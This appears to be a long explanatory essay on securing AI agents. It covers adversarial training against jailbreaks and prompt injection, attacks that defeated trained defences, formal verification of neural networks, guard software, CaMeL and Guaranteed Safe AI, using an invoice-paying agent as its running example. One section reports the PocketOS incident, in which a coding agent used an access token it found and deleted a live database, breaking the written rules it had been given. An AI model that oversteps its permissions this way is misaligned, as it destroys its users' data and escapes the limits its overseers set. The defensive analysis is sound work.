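Even before adversarial training, the classifier reduced the share of continuations with injuries on ordinary stories from about 2.4% to 0.003%. Yet a contractor with the tool needed only 13 minutes on average to find a failure. Adversarial training increased this to 26 minutes, which is an improvement but still far from a classifier that never fails. Redwood later wrote that the project had fallen well short of its goal, and that adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random stories. It also thought that better training choices might have improved the result, so the project didn't show that the method can't work.

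Later attempts have had mixed results. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that train the model itself on examples of attacks. The reported attack success rate against Meta SecAlign was 2%, but it rose to 96% under their attack. Circuit Breakers failed every time. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't generalise, and that developers have to generate new attacks against the current model throughout training. Even then, experience with image classifiers suggests that this protects only against the kinds of attack used in training.

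Filters like Redwood's have done somewhat better. In early 2025 Anthropic published its constitutional classifiers, which learn from examples that a language model writes according to a list of rules. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding one jailbreak that worked across all the forbidden topics, though a participant in a public trial soon afterwards found one.

Later training can also undo the protection. Adam Gleave, who founded the research group FAR.AI and worked on both Go studies, gave an example in *Exploitable by Default*, an early 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. After his team trained GPT-4 further on harmless questions and answers, it became willing to answer harmful questions too. A company that trains an agent on its old invoices should therefore repeat the search for failures afterwards.

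### Whether larger models are harder to attack

In the same interview, Gleave said that bigger models are more robust, but that robustness improves much more slowly than capability. If he's right, developers can't simply wait for bigger models to solve the problem. He expected the gap to widen, so that a model could be superhuman at its work and still far worse than a human at resisting tricks. KataGo is already an example. Searching more positions at each move made it harder to beat, but it could still be beaten when it searched ten million per move.

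The 2026 competition provides little evidence that more capable models are more robust. Across the 13 models, higher scores on a hard science test went with slightly fewer successful attacks, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same science score, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Within the Claude 4.5 family, though, attacks succeeded less often on larger models, at rates of 1.3%, 1.0% and 0.5% from smallest to largest.

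Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more to its robustness than its general capability does. Later figures fit this conclusion. The attack success rate within 15 attempts hardly changed between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but fell by almost two-thirds between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Developers seem to make models robust mainly by working on robustness directly. Comparing models of different sizes can't easily separate the effect of that work from the effect of size, since the companies with the largest models can also spend the most on defences.

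### Making attacks too expensive

Few security measures stop every attacker, and most only have to make attacks unprofitable. Gleave said an undisclosed flaw in a phone's operating system costs around $1 million, which plenty of people in Silicon Valley could afford. Few buy one, because it is hard to make money from it. On this view, an agent doesn't need a perfect model if several layers of defence together make an attack cost more than it earns. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk, and reports that other AI providers also combine prevention, detection and limits on the damage.

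This is a good argument for many uses. An agent that summarises news articles offers a thief little. Nasr and colleagues beat every detector they tried, but they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. An owner can also limit the number of tries. If the company blocks a sender after three suspicious invoices, a 1% success rate per invoice gives that sender a 3% chance of succeeding instead of 63%.

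But layers protect less than you would expect from multiplying their failure rates. Three filters that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through one in 1,000 if their mistakes were independent. An attacker can look for a single message that passes all three, and Nasr and colleagues still got through when they combined several defences. A thief can also open new email accounts, or practise on a rented copy of the same model where nobody is counting failures. Gleave also warned that AI could automate attacks, which would make many unprofitable ones worthwhile.

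Attacking the invoice agent is still profitable for a thief. If one email in 500 succeeds and each success earns £10,000, an email earns £20 on average and costs almost nothing to send. Even if the company made its model ten times harder to fool, each email would still earn £2 on average. The company would do better to use a design that limits what injected text can make the agent do, so that a successful attack earns less.

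## Proving properties of the neural network itself

A search for failures can miss one no matter how long it runs, whereas a formal proof can rule out a type of failure for every input in a given set. If someone proves that a network never labels any picture in a set "race car", no attacker can find a picture in that set that gets this label, however much computing power they have. Attackers can still look outside the set, so the value of a proof depends on how much the set contains and whether the proven property matters.

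### A network with two neurons

Most of the networks that researchers have verified consist mainly of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU is an artificial neuron that passes on a positive number unchanged (it is then "active") and turns a negative number into 0 (it is then "inactive"). Here is a network with two of them, whose input x can be any number from 0 to 1:

- y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

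Suppose the specification requires that y never exceed 0.6. A tester who tries a thousand values of x will find no violation, but this leaves infinitely many values untested. Interval arithmetic covers them all by tracking the lowest and highest value that each part can take:

1. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
2. x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. y is therefore at least 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and at most 1 − 0 = 1.

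Every possible output lies between −0.5 and 1, but this range is too wide to prove that y stays below 0.6. For y to reach 1, ReLU(x) would have to be 1 and ReLU(x − 0.5) would have to be 0, but the first requires x = 1 and the second requires x to be at most 0.5. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same x.

Splitting the problem into cases removes the error. ReLU(x) equals x throughout the range, so only the other neuron needs splitting:

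- If x is at most 0.5, the neuron is inactive and y = x, which lies between 0 and 0.5.
- If x is at least 0.5, the neuron is active and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The true range is therefore 0 to 0.5, and the network meets its specification.

Two cases were enough because only one neuron was undecided, meaning it could be active or inactive depending on the input. Each extra undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so n undecided neurons can require 2^n cases. Ten neurons can require 1,024 cases, and 300 can require about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

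### Collision avoidance for drones

Some of the best-known proofs concern neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that it is clear of conflict. An early design looked up this advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft electronics, so developers tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

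Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, note that earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out faulty advice on inputs between those simulated. Their Reluplex algorithm searches for an input that violates a given property by extending the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It first lets some neurons break the ReLU rule, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only if repeated repairs fail. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. If every case leads to a contradiction, no violating input exists and the property holds.

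| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a set threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
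| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Refuted for 1 network | 11 hours |

The refuted property revealed an input on which the network did not match the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, failed on 35 networks. Here the mistake was in the property, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, which made the behaviour acceptable.

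Katz and colleagues also state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But no known algorithm can always find a counterexample, or rule one out, in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. The difficulty arises because ReLUs can express logic puzzles. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the condition "a or b or c" becomes:

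- 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

This equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly solve every puzzle built from such conditions, and computer scientists have looked for a way to do so for decades without success.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, though, and many practical cases are much easier. Katz and colleagues gave five general-purpose solvers eight simple questions about two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours each. The best of these answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

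### Bounding first and splitting later

Today's best verifiers combine bound propagation, which calculates a range for the network's outputs, with a method of splitting called branch and bound:

1. Try a quick attack, and stop if it finds a counterexample.
2. Calculate bounds on the output for the whole input set, and stop if they prove the property.
3. Otherwise, split the problem in two, either at an undecided neuron or by halving the range of an input, and repeat for each half.

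A verifier can get much tighter bounds than intervals give by finding one straight line that lies below a neuron's output and another that lies above it. In the two-neuron example, ReLU(x − 0.5) is never more than 0.5x and never less than x − 0.5. Subtracting these lines from x shows that y is at least 0.5x and at most 0.5, which gives the true range of 0 to 0.5 without any splitting. Using 0 as the lower line would also be correct, but it would show only that y is at most 1. Because the choice of lines affects how tight the bounds are, α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier at present, adjusts its lines automatically. In a larger network the lines rarely fit so well, so the verifier still has to split.

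*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers did on 3,373 problems in the main track. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple verifier that calculated similar bounds but never split a problem into cases produced only 544 proofs. Three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. Four verifiers solved all 100 logic puzzles that the organisers had turned into networks.

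These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problem sets:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

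A network's number of parameters, the values adjusted in training, is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves few neurons undecided. Similarly, Katz and colleagues found that reducing the permitted change around one ACAS Xu input from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the proof time from four hours to six seconds. The vision transformers are tiny, but the organisers' set leaves out the pictures that a basic method could verify, and transformers are also harder to bound.

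Another verifier, ACT, returned proofs for all 200 of the vision transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This would be a major advance if the proofs are correct. But the set contains almost no pictures with a known counterexample, so it would not expose a verifier that wrongly returned proofs. The organisers also rejected ten of ACT's answers on other problems.

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The organisers rejected one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from fourth-placed NeuralSAT because they were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They found no such errors in the answers from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its makers created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce a written proof for each property they claim to have proved. A simpler program could then check the proof, so nobody would need to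 trust the verifier.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

Branch and bound has to calculate bounds for every layer of a network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that needs only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, runs the network on all of them and chooses the most common label.

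A small alteration to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one, so the vote can change only so much. If the winning label would receive a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no alteration shorter than R can change the result:

- R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to them. If σ = 0.5 and the label receives 90% of the vote, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. After an alteration of length 0.3, the label would still receive at least 75% of the vote.

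The guarantee is statistical because nobody knows p exactly. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the rule of three gives a 95% lower bound of 99.7% on p. The certified radius is then 0.5 × 2.75, or about 1.37, but this procedure may certify too large a radius for up to 5% of pictures. Using more copies and a stricter confidence level makes this mistake rarer but requires running the network more often. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so every prediction requires a vote over noisy copies.

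With this method, Cohen and colleagues obtained a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for alterations shorter than 0.5. This means that the smoothed classifier labelled 49% of the test pictures correctly and would almost certainly keep those labels under any such alteration. No other certified defence was feasible on ImageNet at the time. But an attacker who spread an alteration of this length evenly over the 150,528 values in a standard ImageNet picture could change each value by only a third of a brightness level on a scale of 255. The changes of up to 1% per pixel that made a network mistake a sloth for a race car could be almost eight times as long as the certified limit.

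*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that certified larger radii by adding adversarial training, and mentions research on the method's limits.

The classifiers that Kaulen trained for the 2026 competition are among the best designed to be provable, and they show how much exact proofs can achieve now. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, one of them labels 84% of the unaltered pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN can prove for 66% of the pictures that the label stays correct when every pixel value may change by up to two brightness levels. A similar network labels 57% of the unaltered pictures correctly, and 35% are proven for changes of up to eight levels. Ordinary classifiers label well over 90% of these pictures correctly, so designing a classifier to be provable makes it much less accurate.

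### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step. With the 32-bit numbers that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because it cannot store 100,000,001. A proof that the answer is always 1 would be valid for real numbers, but the computer would still return 0.

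Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this gap can be exploited systematically. They found an efficient way to search for inputs that broke a verifier's robustness claims about an existing network. They also constructed networks that caused another verifier to return wrong results. A dishonest supplier could presumably use the same idea to sell a network that passes verification but violates its specification.

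Verifiers round numbers too. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower, and acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors didn't guarantee correct results. The competition's organisers now check every counterexample with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. If an output violates the property only within a margin of 0.0001, they accept the counterexample but don't use it to penalise a verifier that returned a proof.

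Jia and Rinard propose that verifiers either model the rounding accurately or allow a safe margin for it. This makes proofs harder, but engineers at least know what has to be done. One of the competition's verifiers, PyRAT, already accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### Why the proofs don't carry over to general agents

The invoice company would like a proof that its agent never pays a thief. The most obvious obstacle is the size of the neural network. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as VGG16. Better verifiers and faster chips may narrow this gap, but several other obstacles have little to do with size.

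Language models rely on attention layers, which set how much each word influences the others. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, but an attention layer multiplies together quantities that all depend on the input. If one quantity is x and another is 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1, their product is at most 0.25. Interval arithmetic bounds each quantity separately, so it gives a maximum of 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer, and large language models have dozens of layers. The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three, and α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved.

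Text also has no natural notion of a small change. A picture still shows the same thing if every pixel becomes slightly brighter. But changing one digit of the account number on an invoice sends the money to somebody else, while rewriting the whole covering email may change nothing important.

The sentence classifiers in the competition show one way around this problem. Their creators generated rewordings of a sentence, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turned each rewording into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then had to prove that a small network gives the right label to every point in the smallest box containing all these lists. The proof covers only the small network. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence.

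An agent also acts many times, and each action affects what it reads next. A proof about 20 steps of paying an invoice would need a mathematical model of the bank's website, the supplier and any thief who writes to the company. Researchers can verify networks that steer simple physical systems over time because equations describe how those systems move, but no such equations predict what a thief will write. Even the ACAS Xu proofs each cover a single piece of advice. Katz and colleagues left for later work the question of whether aircraft that follow the advice avoid collisions.

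The most serious obstacle is that nobody has a formal property that means "behaves well", for the same reasons that specifications are hard to write in general. Verifiers check inequalities between a network's outputs, such as whether the score for "strong right" is lower than the other scores. A language model's outputs are probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. A verifier could in principle prove that a certain word never becomes the most likely one, but a model can agree to pay a thief in countless ways, and most of the words it would use are harmless in other contexts.

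### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Bound propagation requires no understanding of how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by first using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what procedure a trained network follows internally. They studied very small transformers, with one attention layer and nothing else, that pick the largest number from a short list.

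The most direct proof is to run the network on every possible list. For example, lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 require about 17 million runs, and each additional number multiplies the total by 64. An explanation of how the network works can make most of these runs unnecessary. If the network finds the maximum by attending most to large numbers, the proof can check how much more attention it gives each number than the smaller ones and cover many lists at once.

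*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A verifier program receives the network and an explanation of it, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy over a stated distribution of inputs. A better explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof, so the method also tests the quality of the explanation.

An accuracy bound of this kind could replace the invoice company's 300,000 trials with a proof that the agent handles at least 99.999% of invoices without a wrongful payment. However, the company would have to describe the distribution of its invoices mathematically, and the existing proofs concern toy networks. Gross and colleagues also found an obstacle that may get worse as networks grow, which they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for every number in a network, and the proof has to assume that the unexplained remainders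 all push the answer in the wrong direction. If 100 remainders can each shift the result by 0.01, the worst total is 1, but with random signs a typical total would be about 0.1. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might accept arguments about the typical case, which could be much tighter but would no longer be proofs.

### Attempts to verify language models

Some recent work tries to replace the language model with something easier to analyse. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) uses the theory of formal languages to look for systematic links between kinds of transformer and kinds of automaton. An automaton is a machine that moves between states by fixed rules, and a weighted automaton attaches a number, such as a probability, to each move. For decades, computer scientists have had good tools for verifying automata with finitely many states. The hard part is likely to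 be finding an automaton that is small enough to analyse but close enough to the language model for the results to apply to it.

Other researchers apply verification to the text that a model might produce. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) uses a logic for statements about probabilities over a limited number of steps, such as that a forbidden word has less than a 1% chance of appearing within the next 20 words. This doesn't require looking inside the network, but the number of possible texts grows very fast. Following only the five most likely words at each step gives about 95 trillion texts of 20 words. The result would also apply only to the prompt that was checked, and an attacker can write a different one. *Lumos* (2025) aims to certify whole systems built around language models.

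NeuralSAT's developers are working on bounds for GPT models. Ladner and colleagues list a September 2026 paper of their own whose title describes steps "towards" verifying large ones. The largest transformers in the competition's results, however, are image models.

### Whether uniform parts make networks easier to analyse

The competition gives some support to the view Kohli expressed in his interview with Wiblin and Harris, that networks are easier to analyse than ordinary programs because they use only a few simple operations. α,β-CROWN used the same basic method to verify networks for aircraft, power grids, malware detection and databases. Verifying ordinary software can involve loops, shared memory and calls to other people's code. A single pass through a network usually has none of these, and it always finishes, so the halting problem doesn't arise.

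However, a network's uniform parts are easier to calculate with than to reason about. A programmer can state what a payment function must return, verify the function separately and rely on that result when verifying the rest of the program. Usually nobody can state what a single neuron is for, so the verifier has to work through the whole network from input to output. Explanations like those of Gross and colleagues might eventually provide such statements for parts of a network, but so far they do so only for toy networks.

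An agent also loses much of the advantage Kohli saw, because it runs its language model in a loop. The model makes one pass to produce each word and adds that word to its input before the next pass, until it stops or calls a tool. The tools bring other people's code into the loop. Kohli's argument is therefore strongest for small networks that do a narrow job in one pass.

Small networks could still be useful to the invoice company. The sentence-classifier paper suggests using verified networks as filters that screen what a larger system receives. The company could train a small classifier to pick out emails that announce new bank details, and then prove that it gives the same answer throughout each box of similar messages. The proof would apply to the filter but not to the agent behind it. The company doesn't need a neural network to enforce the rule that money may go only to the account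 on the register. Ordinary software can do that and is much easier to verify.

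## Proving properties of the software around the model

The invoice company can't yet prove anything useful about the language model inside its agent, but it can prove properties of the program that sends the money. If nothing else can reach the bank, the proof holds whatever the model writes. This guard program must be simple enough for someone to check every path through it.

### A guard for the invoice agent

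In this design the agent can't pay anyone itself. It sends the guard a request that names an order, a bank account and an amount, and the guard follows these steps:

1. Lock the order until the request is finished, so that no other request can use it.
2. Refuse if the supplier isn't on the register, or if the account isn't the one the register lists for that supplier.
3. Refuse if the amount differs from the total on the purchase order or is more than £10,000.
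4. Refuse if the order is already marked as paid.
5. Mark the order as paid, then instruct the bank.

Every refusal goes to a clerk.

The proof is short. The guard instructs the bank only at step 5, which it reaches only if the checks in steps 2 to 4 pass. Every payment therefore goes to the registered account for the ordered amount, and no order is paid twice as long as nothing erases the paid mark. The proof holds however the model behaves, even if it is following a thief's instructions.

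The proof's validity depends on small details. Without the lock, two simultaneous requests could both go through because the order was still unpaid when each was checked. If the guard marked the order as paid only after the bank replied, a lost reply would leave a paid order marked unpaid. When the guard marks the order first, a dropped connection can leave the supplier waiting for payment until a clerk notices. The company prefers this fault because it tolerates 100 times as many late payments as wrongful ones.

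| What goes wrong | Does the guard prevent it? |
|---|---|
| An email tells the agent to use a new bank account | Yes |
| The agent misreads £125 as £1,250 | Yes |
| The agent pays the same order twice | Yes |
| The supplier delivers 98 chairs and bills for 100 | Only if the guard also checks delivery records |
| Staff enter the same order twice | No |
| An employee orders goods from a friend that nobody needs | No |
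| A thief persuades a clerk to change the register | No |

In the last three cases the guard works correctly but the records it relies on are wrong.

The guard also creates work for the clerks. Genuine invoices often differ from the order because of delivery charges or price changes, and if 10% of them do, the clerks get 100 referrals a day. The company could let the guard accept invoices up to £5 over the order. It could then prove only that no payment is more than £5 over, and it would lose £5,000 a day if every payment were £5 over.

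All of this assumes that the agent's permissions give it no other way to reach the bank and don't let it edit the orders or the register.

### The PocketOS deletion

In late April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds. Car rental companies use PocketOS's software for reservations and payments. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account.

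The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that its credentials didn't match. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, it tried to fix this by using an access token it had found to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the live data. The Verge warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account of its actions, which is weak evidence.

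What Railway's system allowed is easier to establish, and Crane blamed it more than he blamed the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that a single call could delete a volume without any confirmation, that the backups were on the same volume, and that the token worked across environments. Several ordinary restrictions would have changed the outcome:

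- PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. If the token had allowed only that, Railway would have refused the deletion.
- A token limited to staging couldn't have touched the live volume.
- If Railway had asked a person to confirm, that person could have said no. (A confirmation that the agent can give itself adds little.)
- With recent backups stored elsewhere, the agent could still have deleted the database, but PocketOS could have restored it quickly.

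None of these needs a better model or a mathematical proof. Crane says the agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had broken, so written rules were already in place.

*Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (Tom's Hardware) reported that months of customer data were lost, but The Verge reported that the data was eventually recovered. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage.

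The general rule, which security engineers call least privilege, is to give each program only the permissions it needs. Agents make this rule harder to follow. An ordinary program uses the token its programmer gave it, but this agent found another one in a file unrelated to its task. The owner therefore has to restrict every credential the agent could find, including ones nobody meant it to use.

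### Handing control to a simpler program

Refusing a payment is safe because an invoice can wait. A drone in flight can't simply refuse to act, so it needs something else to take over. In runtime assurance, a simple controller that engineers have verified stands ready to replace a complex one that they haven't. Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on formal methods, describes one version, the black-box simplex architecture, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). It works like this:

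1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts where the action would leave the drone, and checks whether the simple controller could still bring it to safety from there.
3. If so, the drone carries out the action. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately.

Suppose a drone is flying at its top speed of 10 metres per second towards a fence 25 metres away. The simple controller can brake at 4 metres per second squared or better, so it needs at most 12.5 metres to stop. The complex controller proposes flying straight on for a second, which the monitor allows because it would leave 15 metres. The complex controller then proposes another second, which would leave only 5 metres, so the simple controller takes over with 15 metres left and stops the drone at least 2.5 metres from the fence.

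The engineers have to verify the monitor, the simple controller and the braking figure, but not the complex controller. They also don't have to predict the whole flight, because the monitor checks only a step or two ahead. Ammann uses this point to answer critics who say that guarantees would cover too short a time to be useful.

The invoice agent's simple controller is the rule "send it to a clerk", which works at any point before the payment goes out. Some other jobs have no fallback this simple. If an agent moving a customer database to a new system stops halfway, the customers may be worse off than if it had carried on. Someone would have to write and verify a procedure for undoing the move before the agent starts.

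### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, protects agents against prompt injection by keeping the planning away from text that strangers write. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as an example of the Dual LLM pattern, which uses two language models. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the invoice that a supplier, Harris, emailed today:

1. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The plan is to find the email, extract the order number and amount, look up Harris's account on the register, and pay.
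2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan one line at a time.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the second model, which has no tools and can only return the order number and the amount.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin, so the amount carries the label "from Harris's email".
5. Before using a tool, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. For example, the policy may say that account numbers must come from the register.

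The security claim is that text in the email can't add a step to the plan or send data anywhere the policy forbids. This doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack, because the planner never reads the email and the second model has no tools to misuse. But the email can still contain a false amount, and if the policy accepts amounts from emails, CaMeL will pay £9,000 on a £900 order. The company therefore still needs its guard.

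This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in agents' everyday tasks, CaMeL was substantially more secure than three other defences, with a "comparatively modest utility cost". The loss should be greatest when the agent has to read something before it can know what to do. If a user says "do whatever my accountant's email asks", the planner can't write the plan without reading the email, which the design forbids.

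*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which parts of a system a program can reach. If the sandbox permits email at all, an injected instruction can send out secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because it tracks where the contents came from. But the paper also finds that CaMeL's restricted Python keeps features that make it hard to prove where information can flow, and it recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that always end.

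### What it costs to prove ordinary software correct

The company's guard is short enough to check by hand, but an attacker who controls the operating system it runs on can bypass the guard. The best-known attempt to prove an operating system's code correct involves seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access).

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, verified 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It did not verify the 600 lines of assembly code or the code that starts the system. The proof is 200,000 lines long, about 27 lines for every verified line of C. The project took about 25 person-years. About 20 went into the proof, including new tools and research, compared with just over two for designing and writing the kernel. The team estimated that proving a second kernel of the same kind would take about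 six person-years.

The first proof showed that the C code does what its specification describes, assuming the compiler and hardware work correctly. Verifying the code also uncovered 144 defects that had not surfaced in earlier use of the kernel. Verified components have since performed well in practice. *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for Ammann's programme, cites a US military research project in which systems with verified components, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

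AI could plausibly make proofs much easier to produce, because a simple program can reject any that contain mistakes. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues put such a checker at a few hundred lines of code. Early in 2025, Ammann reported that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

But a competition problem can be solved on its own, whereas the seL4 proof needed more than 150 properties of the kernel, most of them interrelated. The evidence that AI has reduced the labor of writing software is stronger. According to Ammann's plan, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, which would have taken human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. The plan also notes that the ability to verify software hasn't kept pace, and describes proofs that take less labor as something AI tools "stand to" deliver. A persuasive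 test would be to verify another system of seL4's size with AI and record how many hours it takes.

Even if proofs took no effort, people would still have to write and check the specification. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on that specification as machines take over the proving. An AI could correctly prove that the guard never pays an order twice, while nobody notices that staff can enter the same order under two numbers.

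### Guaranteed Safe AI

A guard checks outputs, such as instructions to a bank. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to check outcomes too, such as whether anyone gets hurt. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

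"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect is a level 1 world model, and one that human experts have fully audited is level 3. A plain-language specification that an AI interprets, much like OpenAI's Model Spec, is level 2. The invoice guard's handwritten rules are a level 3 specification, and a level 7 specification would encode everything people might want in every context. For verifiers, ad hoc testing is level 1, and a strong guarantee requires level 8 or higher.

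The guarantee is only as good as the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a system that is proved safe according to the model is actually safe with a probability of at least:

- (1 − ε)^n

The invoice agent takes 20 steps per invoice and is allowed at most one wrongful payment per 100,000 invoices. Guaranteeing this requires an ε of at most about one in two million. Testing would have to cover six million steps without an error to show that ε is this low, by the rule of three. That is 300,000 invoices, the same number the company needed to test the agent without any proof.

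The proof still has an advantage when the company replaces its language model every 90 days, because the company can keep a world model it has already tested, while it has to start testing the agent again. Ammann makes a similar point about spreading the effort over many AI systems.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that formal verification won't produce strong guarantees about the physical world soon. Its main example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about whether the lander would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to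 40%.

Dickson thinks the most worrying AI risks are even harder to model. To predict whether a new virus is harmful, he argues, you would have to simulate the 36 trillion cells of a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The model would also need accurate starting data, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. He accepts that AI will help with proofs but sees little sign that it will solve these modelling problems. A buyer also can't easily tell whether their machine is the one the proof describes.

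Ammann replies that a world model can be vague as long as it's never wrong. The drone's model predicts only that its braking will be at least 4 metres per second squared. For the virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could let it into a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone, and there is no need to simulate a body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts. She proposes cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware to show that a proof belongs to a particular machine.

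Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, has a simpler answer for machines that make DNA. A safety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine can't make anything else. This seems to me the strongest reply, because it requires checking sequences against a list instead of solving an open problem in biology.

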